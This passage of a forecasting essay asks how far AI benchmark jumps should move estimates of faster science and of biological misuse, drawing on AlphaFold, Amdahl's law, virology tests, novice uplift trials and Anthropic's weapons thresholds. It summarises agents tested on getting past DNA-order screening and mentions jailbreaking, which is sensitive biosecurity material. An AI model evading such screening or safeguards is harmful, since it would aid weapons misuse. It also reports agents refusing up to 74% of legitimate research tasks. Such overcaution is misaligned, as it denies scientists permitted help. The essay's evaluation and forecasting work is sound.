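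The method estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't create an acceleration. But this correction works only if all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, and Lewis doubts that they do. He calls his explanation far from conclusive, but it means the index and the time horizons may share a flaw, so their agreement about 2024 confirms less than agreement between two unrelated measures would.

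### Too much software?

Another objection is that general measures mostly reflect programming and mathematics. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The mix also differs between indices. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. Anthropic's mix is probably closer to SpatialBench, where agents write code to analyse data.

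The usual reply is that abilities rise together. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate nearly as strongly across categories as within them, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. This supports using a general index to predict the direction of change in biology, but not inferring a biology score directly from a software trend. The forecaster in the example therefore fitted the line to scores on the narrow benchmark itself.

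One number also can't capture a developer's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". A forecaster who predicts a Claude model's score from a line fitted to Gemini models could mistake this pattern for a breakthrough in the field. Comparing each model with its own developer's earlier models avoids most of the problem.

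A more direct remedy is an index for one field. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one for cybersecurity, which combines about fifteen benchmarks to check whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had claimed. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. LatchBio's growing collection of tests could supply much of the data for a similar index in biology. But tests from one company share its approach to task design and grading, so a forecaster would want to include benchmarks from other groups before treating a shared rise in scores as progress in biology.

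## Should a jump bring forward estimates of faster science?

A jump on a narrow benchmark should bring forward estimates of when science will speed up only as much as the tested task was holding science back. Protein structure prediction is the best historical case. Scores jumped in 2018 and again in 2020, and structural biologists benefited almost at once. But drug development still depends on slow steps that the jumps didn't affect.

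### Protein folding's long stall

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers hand out sequences whose structures are unpublished or nearly solved, and each group has three weeks to return its predictions.

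The main score is the average of four percentages, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as follows:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within $d$ ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of these atoms within the four distances scores 55. The score gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing grading can't explain a stall in it.

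According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly on moderately difficult proteins from the mid-1990s to 2016, while the difficult ones remained intractable. In 2016 the best groups scored only about 40 on the hardest targets, which don't detectably resemble any known structure. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 on such targets in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold2's median across all targets was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts in the range of experimental structures.

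The two jumps differed in how much of the progress other groups shared. In 2018 the second- and third-placed groups scored 52.5 and 52.4, so several groups shared about two thirds of the rise since 2016. In 2020 AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. All the groups faced the same targets, so an easier set can't explain that lead, and the answers were unpublished, which rules out memorisation.

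### What changed quickly

One of the 2020 targets was a receptor from a single-celled organism. AlphaFold2 scored about 80 on it and the next best group about 55. Andrei Lupas, a biologist whose group had X-ray data for this protein, told *Nature* that the AlphaFold2 model gave his group the structure in half an hour, after they had spent a decade trying.

This was possible because X-ray crystallography records only half of the information needed to reconstruct a structure. Researchers can estimate the missing half from a model that is already close to the true structure, but not from a rough one. A prediction that scores 55 usually has the right overall shape but is still too inaccurate for this purpose. Usefulness therefore rose even more abruptly than the score.

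By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times the number determined by experiment. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Researchers chose whether to use it, so part of the difference may be that productive groups adopted it first. The count also excludes biologists who no longer needed an experiment because the prediction was good enough.

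AlphaFold's predictions aren't always good enough to replace experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions directly with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. Many matched closely, but some differed from the data even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were very high. They recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

### What didn't

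Drug developers often use a protein's structure to search for molecules that bind to it. *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (Lyu et al., 2024) compared searches using AlphaFold2's predictions with searches using experimental structures for two human receptors. In laboratory tests of hundreds of the suggested molecules, a similar share from each search bound to their target. A company with a good prediction may therefore not need to wait for an experimental structure to start searching.

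But finding a molecule that binds is an early step. The company must still turn it into a drug that reaches the right tissue, show that it is safe, and test in clinical trials whether changing this protein helps patients. Development usually takes more than ten years, and an accurate structure shortens only a small part of it. A drug project that began with a prediction released in 2021 would ordinarily still be unfinished in 2026. So the lack of a wave of new medicines by now is weak evidence against AlphaFold's eventual effect, but a forecaster who expected one within five years of the CASP result would have been wrong.

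### Instant analysis and a 25% gain

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster step speeds up a whole job. If a task takes a share $f$ of a project's time, and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

Suppose data analysis takes a fifth of a project's time. Even if it becomes instantaneous, the other four fifths remain, and the project runs at most $1/0.8=1.25$ times as fast.

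| Share of the project | Task twice as fast | Task ten times as fast | Task instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

As the first row shows, doubling the speed of the analysis already delivers almost half of the possible gain, so later improvements to the same task matter little.

A benchmark jump can speed up a project even less than the table suggests, because someone has to check the agent's work. Suppose checking an analysis takes a fifth as long as doing it by hand, and the analyst redoes every one that fails. The project then runs 1.11 times as fast as it did without AI if the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and 1.16 times as fast if it succeeds 90% of the time. The 20-point jump in the pass rate shortens the project by only about 4%. If the agent became so reliable that the laboratory stopped checking, the speedup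 would approach the full 1.25. The last few points on a benchmark may therefore matter more to a laboratory than a large jump in the middle of the scale.

The share $f$ should be a share of elapsed time, which can differ a lot from the share of hours worked. If a laboratory runs its next experiment while it analyses the last one, faster analysis may not shorten the project at all. But data often go unanalysed for weeks until a computational specialist is free, and an agent that removes this delay as well as the work saves much more time than the specialist would have spent on the analysis.

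### When the arithmetic fails

Amdahl's law assumes that only the speed of one step in a project changes. Faster analysis can break this assumption by changing which experiments a laboratory runs.

Suppose a project has four rounds of experiments, each with eight weeks at the bench and two weeks of analysis. It takes 40 weeks, and instant analysis would cut that to 32, making the project 1.25 times as fast. If the team also uses the agent to examine each result more thoroughly, and so chooses better experiments and needs only two rounds, the project takes 16 weeks and runs 2.5 times as fast. Analysis took only a fifth of the original time, but doing it better also halved the bench work.

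Laboratories can also run experiments they would once have avoided because nobody could handle the data, or skip experiments, as AlphaFold2 allowed many biologists to do. The arithmetic can also overstate the gain. If an agent proposes a hundred promising candidates a week and the laboratory can test five, the agent has only lengthened the queue for testing.

A forecaster therefore needs to ask what kind of task the benchmark contains. SpatialBench tests how well a model analyzes experiments that a laboratory has already run, so a jump there mainly saves analysts' time. Any larger effect would depend on what scientists do with the faster answers. A benchmark that tests how well a model predicts experimental results is closer to testing how well it can choose which experiments to run.

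### Can models predict an experiment yet?

One such test is AssayBench, in which models rank genes by their likely effect in a CRISPR screen. Its results are sobering. De Brouwer and colleagues compared leading models with a baseline that ignores the experiment's details and ranks genes by how often they had mattered in earlier experiments of the same broad type. Scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (ideal).

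| Method | 334 test entries, published after 2021 | 19 newest screens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Gene-frequency baseline | 0.133 | 0.089 |

The simple baseline is close behind the best model. On the main test set, Gemini 3 Pro and the baseline had almost the same hit rate, about 22% after an adjustment for screens with few hits. Gemini did better because it ranked the strongest genes higher and made fewer mistakes about the direction of an effect.

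Scores fell by about 30% on the newest screens, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. Memorisation can't explain all of this fall, because the gene-frequency baseline also fell by a third, and it uses only screens published before 2021. The newest screens are also a different mix, with 17 of the 19 measuring some molecular signal inside the cell, compared with about 12% of the main test set, and they come from only five publications. Gemini's higher scores on screens from highly cited papers are better evidence of memorisation, because those papers are more likely to appear in its training data.

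A perfect score of 1 is out of reach because biological experiments are noisy. When De Brouwer and colleagues used one run of a screen to predict a repeat, the prediction scored nearly twice as high as Gemini's. If a new model closed most of this gap on screens published after its training, that would be a much better reason to expect faster biology than another 20 points on SpatialBench, because laboratories could test a short list of genes instead of more than ten thousand. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add new screens every quarter, which would make this check possible. The models they tested are no longer the best, so newer ones may already score higher.

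### Good at short tests, lost in a long job

A model that does well at designing and predicting may not be able to run a project. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of its short life-science tests. Opus 5 scored 42.5% against 41.4% on designing proteins to a specification, and 47.7% against 45.8% on predicting how mutations affect a protein. It led by 10 points on extending laboratory protocols but trailed by almost 6 on finding errors in protocols.

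The order reversed in the 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaigns, where Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one Opus 5 run delivered 17 and the other delivered none. A forecaster who used the short tests to predict which model would speed up a laboratory more would have picked the wrong one, at least in this case.

The evidence is weak because there were only three runs, two of which used an early snapshot of Opus 5. If both models finished such campaigns half the time, the same pattern would occur one time in eight.

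Anthropic's RNA test, with eight attempts per model, is weak evidence in the same direction. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 when both worked from scratch. In another version, the models could read eight scored reports of earlier attempts and had up to 24 hours to improve on them. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 in that version on every measure except one. Learning from earlier results is a large part of research, and short tests mostly leave it out.

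OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) shows similarly uneven gains within one benchmark. GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-science model, passed 36.1% of 750 research tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. The gain was 15 percentage points on text-only tasks and 6 on tasks with figures, data files or web links. Laboratory work involves many figures and data files, so the overall gain probably overstates the help a working scientist would notice. OpenAI says the scores aren't a direct measure of research impact.

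### The view from inside AI companies

AI research should be one of the first fields to speed up. Its experiments run on computers, its researchers can write code, and AI companies have the newest models before anyone else. If AI hasn't transformed the pace of work there, a forecaster should be cautious about predicting that it will soon do so in a field where experiments require growing cells.

The acceleration Anthropic reported in July fell short of a sustained doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

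Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could be a major source of recent gains without raising the overall pace of progress if other sources of progress had become harder to find. A lab can also release models more often by splitting the same progress into smaller steps. His statement is more recent, and the situation may have changed, but he made it in an interview and without a measurement that would settle the matter.

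"No doubling" is also consistent with a large speedup. A company working 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI could truthfully report no doubling, even though AI had cut the time its work takes by 44%. Forecasters would learn more from an estimate with a range than from a statement that a threshold hasn't been crossed.

Outsiders can't easily produce that estimate. METR had unusual access when it examined the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

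A public experiment gives a clearer but narrower result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique that improves AI training as much as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, but this experiment suggests that models can be much better at those skills than at inventing something new. The experiment covers only one human invention, and others may be easier to match.

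### How strong is the case for updating?

The case for bringing forecasts forward after a jump rests partly on AlphaFold, which became a useful tool within months of its better score. Agents could spread even faster, because a laboratory that already has its data on a computer needs no new equipment to try one. Waiting for proof of faster science also has a drawback, because by the time a field has completed enough projects to show an effect, the models behind it will be out of date.

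A better argument, I think many forecasters would agree, is about several jumps together.

Suppose analysis takes 20% of a project, reading and planning 15%, and writing 15%. Automating only the writing speeds the project up by a factor of 1.18. If agents already do the analysis, reading and planning, automating the writing raises the total speedup from 1.54 to 2, a further gain of 30%. The same benchmark jump therefore speeds up a project more when it lets agents automate one of the last computational steps than when it lets them automate the first.

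The case against updating much is that AlphaFold was an unusual benchmark success. A CASP entry predicts a protein structure that nobody has published, which is what a structural biologist wants. When the score rose, the product improved by the same amount. A SpatialBench pass reproduces a number that an expert has already worked out from a prepared file, and its value to science depends on the work before and after that step. Even for AlphaFold, the best estimate of the effect on experimental output is about 40%, in the field where the tool fits best.

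A jump on one analysis benchmark is a good reason to expect that kind of analysis to become cheap sooner. It should barely change the date at which the whole field is expected to speed up, unless analysis is the field's main bottleneck or laboratories have begun to choose different experiments because of the jump. Estimates should move more after a jump in predicting unpublished results, or after jumps that together cover most of the work in a project.

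### Measuring the speedup itself

The most direct evidence of faster science would be the time laboratories take to complete projects, from the first sample to a finding that another experiment has confirmed. Counting papers is easier but misleading, since AI also makes papers easier to write. Comparing project times over the years can mislead too, because laboratories may take on harder projects once they have better tools. Projects would then take as long as before, even though laboratories were achieving more.

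Laboratory throughput responds sooner, so a forecaster could track how many candidates a laboratory tests each month and how many of them work. If the number of tests stays flat while the share of successes rises, AI is probably helping to choose experiments. If agents produce more analyses but neither figure changes, something other than analysis is the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly groups its indicators into inputs such as the use of agents, the research process, and outputs such as experiments and lines of code. Heavy use of agents shows that researchers find them worth using, but it doesn't show that they lead to discoveries.

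Controlled trials are the best way to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Researchers would randomly assign projects to teams with and without agents and compare how long they take. The smaller the speedup, the more projects the trial would need. Suppose the typical project takes between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median duration. Detecting a 1.25-fold speedup with 80% probability would then require about 160 projects. If AI were already doubling the pace of laboratory work, fewer than 20 would be enough to detect it with the same probability.

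Asking scientists how much time AI saves them is no substitute for timing their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' error about their own speed is still a good reason to time the work.

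## Should a jump bring forward estimates of biological misuse?

A jump on a virology question test should now barely move estimates of biological misuse. The leading model outscored most expert virologists on the best-known test in April 2025, yet novices who used models of that generation did no better at core laboratory tasks than novices without them. An increase in the laboratory work that people or robots can complete would be a much better reason to bring the estimates forward.

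### Questions that virologists mostly get wrong

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Of its 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, 172 require the test-taker to interpret images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

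Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The virologists who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time. In April 2025 the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities.

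In July 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 0.45 for Sonnet 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.59 for Opus 5. A chart of the Opus models alone would show a jump of 12 points in two months. With six statements per question, this is a rise from about 88% to 92% in accuracy per statement. The gain is probably real, because 12 points is more than twice the unpaired standard error if Anthropic used all 172 image questions. The 3 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 could easily be luck, especially since Anthropic reports each model's best score from several training snapshots.

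Anthropic treats the virologists' average as its threshold for notable capability, and even Sonnet 5 scored twice that. Earlier models had already passed this threshold, so the jump to 0.59 did not cross a new one. More than a year before the jump, the test could already no longer rule out expert-level virology knowledge.

### A condition met years early

The 2025 survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the most direct attempt to connect this test to the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the risk in 2028. Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents then estimated the risk again for each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming a model showed that capability in the first quarter of 2026.

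The paper's abstract links several capabilities combined to the rise in the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives 1.5% for the virology test alone. Some of the other capabilities led to similar increases, and the generalists' answers were close to the experts'.

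Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best of the five teams until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, three months before the paper's date.

Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert should now estimate the annual risk at 1.5%. A consistent forecaster who estimates the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% after a pass must think a pass by early 2026 has at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That forecaster should have found o3's result alarming.

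The follow-up survey doesn't show that kind of alarm. Parry and colleagues ran it later in 2025, after o3's result was known, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. Their definition was broader, counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. But the panel was different, and some respondents may not have known about o3. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

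One possible explanation is that the experts in the first survey imagined something more capable than o3. A person who beats a top team of virologists at troubleshooting usually has years of laboratory experience, so the experts may have pictured an AI system with the same practical competence. They would also have inferred from a pass in early 2026 that AI in general was years ahead of their expectations, and some of the increase to 1.5% may reflect that inference.

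### Help on a screen and help at the bench

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had mid-2025 language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Of the 57 participants, 47 had technical backgrounds and 10 came from fields such as English and philosophy. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

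The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from novices passing on a model's answer, sometimes after making it worse. The participants knew whether they were in the group with models, which could have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

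In a laboratory, people have to do the work themselves rather than pass on an answer. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with models of the same generation, in which 153 novices attempted five tasks, from accurate pipetting to producing a harmless virus. After the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was clearest in growing human cells, where 69% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the novices with models finished about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

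The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the three core tasks, but only nine people in the whole trial did. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. But it was large enough to test the 27% success rate that forecasters had expected for the model group. At that rate, about 21 of the group's 77 members would have finished, and only four did. The result is strong evidence against a large benefit from those models and weak evidence against a doubling.

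Some of the failures came from the models, which often suggested incorrect sequences and materials in the molecular cloning task. Novices with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Better models might not make them, so this part of the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results could close even if users' manual skills don't improve.

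Hong and colleagues made the work easier than real misuse would be by supplying the laboratory and materials and using models without safety classifiers. But they allowed only eight weeks and no human help, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

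Anthropic's May 2025 trial is closer to the computer-based result. It tested planning, not laboratory work. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that Anthropic activated stricter protections in response.

### Agents that do part of the work

Uplift trials measure how well a person performs with a chatbot, but an AI agent can do some of the steps itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, programming a laboratory robot to join them, and getting past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to detect dangerous orders. A program graded the results.

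For comparison, Liu and colleagues collected 175 hours of work from biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists averaged 0.33 on fragment design and 0.20 on programming the robot, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and 1.00. Agents did worst on the screening task, which has no published protocol, and several of the newest models refused to attempt it.

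The human scores probably understate biologists' ability. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, but the test required them to write code, and some made programming errors. Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task. The comparison shows that agents outperform biologists who have to write code, which is a narrower result than outperforming them at biology.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a standard kit and a camera view of the robot. A person loaded the model's code and reported any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better success rate than in simulation, apparently because the model had to fix every error before the real robot could continue. Here the computer score understated what the model could do physically, the reverse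 of the result with the novices. But the experiment covered one short, well-documented procedure, whereas growing cells takes weeks of tending living material.

The fragment-design scores are more relevant to a forecast than another virology score, because choosing the right DNA was one of the steps where novices didn't get the help they needed from models in 2025. If current models can choose it reliably, more novices should get past that step, though they would still have to complete the bench work that follows.

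A capable model is also less useful for misuse if it refuses to answer. Latch Biosecurity, which sells biosecurity tests and audits to AI companies, measures refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), using 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that hide a hazard in a realistic project. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, agents refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused both kinds about equally often. Most refusals came from the AI companies' filters before the model began to reason, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a system can recognise a disguised threat.

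Latch Biosecurity's other benchmarks cover both the development of biological threats and defences against them. A jump on the defensive tests, such as those on respiratory-virus surveillance or vaccines, would be a reason to lower estimates of harm if health agencies used the capability. A forecaster who counts only threat-related capabilities will overestimate harm.

### How Anthropic turns scores into decisions

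Anthropic has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, the non-novel threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. A model crosses CB-2, the novel threshold, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

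The Virology Capabilities Test counts towards CB-1, along with two long virology tasks and a test of evading DNA-order screening. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the long tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold for notable capability, but stayed below even the lower level of concern on the screening test. Anthropic says it's hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does, with protections that include real-time classifiers, controlled exemptions for approved users, and security against theft of the model.

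Anthropic had already treated the weaker Sonnet 4.6 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the 12-point jump on the virology test didn't change Opus 5's classification. It argues that a model's exact capability level matters less once the protections are in place. That is reasonable for deciding on protections, but it means that models of very different ability share the label, which makes the label a poor guide for forecasters.

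CB-2 depends much more on judgement. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, yet Anthropic judged it the weaker model for this purpose, partly because of its failures in the protein-design campaigns. Anthropic ran no new uplift trials or expert red-teaming on the model because it didn't think Opus 5 was ahead of Mythos 5.

Anthropic has become less sure whether its strongest models fall below CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold. In June, it said that placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was a much less clear decision than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold in August, so the two decisions may not have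 used the same standard.

Human trials still inform these decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a November trial in which 16 participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another 16 on one about rare earths. Each participant had 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misidentified small variations on existing work as novel.

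The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between models released less than two months apart, but the plans remained mostly unworkable. If poor judgement keeps a model below CB-2, the time saved could double again without adding much danger. An improvement in judgement could then make all the accumulated ability useful at once, much as learning one rule can let a model solve a group of benchmark tasks.

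This is essentially Mowshowitz's worry. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2 and sees only a small chance that such an incremental improvement was enough to cross it. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failings, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic publishes the scores it considers notable on its automated tests, but reaching them doesn't settle the CB-2 decision.

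Other critics have proposed remedies. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should commit in advance to the results that would trigger each extra precaution, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning afterwards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026, and calls for new CB-2 tests, more trials with people, and independent risk assessments. Warning levels would help most with gradual progress. They would help less with a sudden improvement in a model's judgement, unless the tests included long, open-ended projects in which poor judgement causes visible failures.

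### Do skill and materials still set the limit?

One view is that biological misuse depends mainly on practical skill and access to materials, so better answers from a model make little difference. Hong and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for this view. Before that trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had described research on the subject as nascent and often speculative. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also suggests that safeguards and controls on materials matter a great deal. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, with protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and a legal requirement for DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

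The opposing view is that AI is removing these limits. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

Hong and colleagues' trial also partly supports this view. More than half of the novices without a model managed to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some practical skills may therefore be a weaker barrier than biologists assume, with or without AI. But molecular cloning and virus production were much harder than expected, and the models' errors made cloning harder.

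The evidence favours the view that practical limits matter most for mid-2025 models. It is unclear whether this holds for the models of late 2026, because the strongest evidence for those limits comes from models that made mistakes newer ones may avoid. Neither argument is much use for judging how hard it is to obtain materials, since the trial supplied them and most benchmarks don't cover them.

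The two views predict different results on some measures and the same result on others:

| Measure | If skill and materials remain the limit | If agents are removing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Virology question tests | Scores rise | Scores rise |
| Novices in a laboratory with current models | Success stays near 5% to 7% | Success rises well above 7% |
| DNA designs and material requests for novices' tasks | More are correct, but few more tasks succeed | More are correct, and many more tasks succeed |
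| Robots carrying out several linked procedures | People often have to step in | People rarely have to step in |
| Tests of DNA-order screening | Screening still stops the agents | Agents get past it more often |

A jump on the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't favor either view, because both predict it. A jump on tests of DNA design is some evidence that agents are removing one obstacle, and that evidence becomes much stronger if novices then finish more of their tasks. Results on order screening give evidence about access to materials, which no virology score can measure.

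Repeating the novice trial with current models would be the most informative test. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of outbreak risk for 2028 was 1.3% if 50% of these novices succeeded, nearly twice their estimate if 25% did.

A trial with about 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, so a repeat the size of the first would almost certainly reveal an uplift that large. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 650 people in each group. If progress is as slow as the respondents expect, another trial of 153 people would probably find no significant difference again, even if the models had become more helpful. Researchers could learn more from a small trial by recording how far each novice gets. In 2025 the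 group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which the count of finished tasks did not show.

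## How far should one new score move a forecast?

A new score should raise a forecast only if the score is more likely when the capability is near than when it is far. A jump that would probably have happened in either case is weak evidence, however large it is.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that agents will be able to run a certain kind of laboratory project by a set date. "Near" means they will, and "far" means they won't. A new model then gets a surprising score on a narrow benchmark that covers part of the work. As with rule-out tests, the forecaster can use Bayes' rule and multiply the odds that the capability is near by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the score if the capability is near, divided by its probability if far.

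The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forecast starts at a 30% chance that the capability is near, or odds of 3 to 7. If the tester also changed the harness and the task set, a jump might have a probability of 0.5 if the capability is near and 0.3 if it is far, since those changes alone can raise a score. The ratio is 1.67, which moves the odds to 5 to 7 and the forecast to 42%. For a jump that testers replicate on fixed tasks in a fixed harness, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.1, which would raise the forecast from 30% to 63%. For a stall, they might be 0.35 and 0.5, which would lower it from 30% to 23%.

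| Result | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, changed harness and tasks | 1.67 | 16% | 42% | 71% |
| Jump, replicated on fixed harness and tasks | 4 | 31% | 63% | 86% |
| Stall | 0.7 | 7% | 23% | 51% |

The ratio would be closer to 1 if the rise were within the standard error, or if a capability index had already predicted it.

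The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a jump when the capability is far away. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the replicated jump raises the forecast only to 46%. If it is 0.05, the forecast rises to 77%. A forecaster could estimate it from past cases, but there are few of them. Suppose 2 of 20 earlier benchmarks jumped this much when the capability was far away. The 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so the new forecast could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

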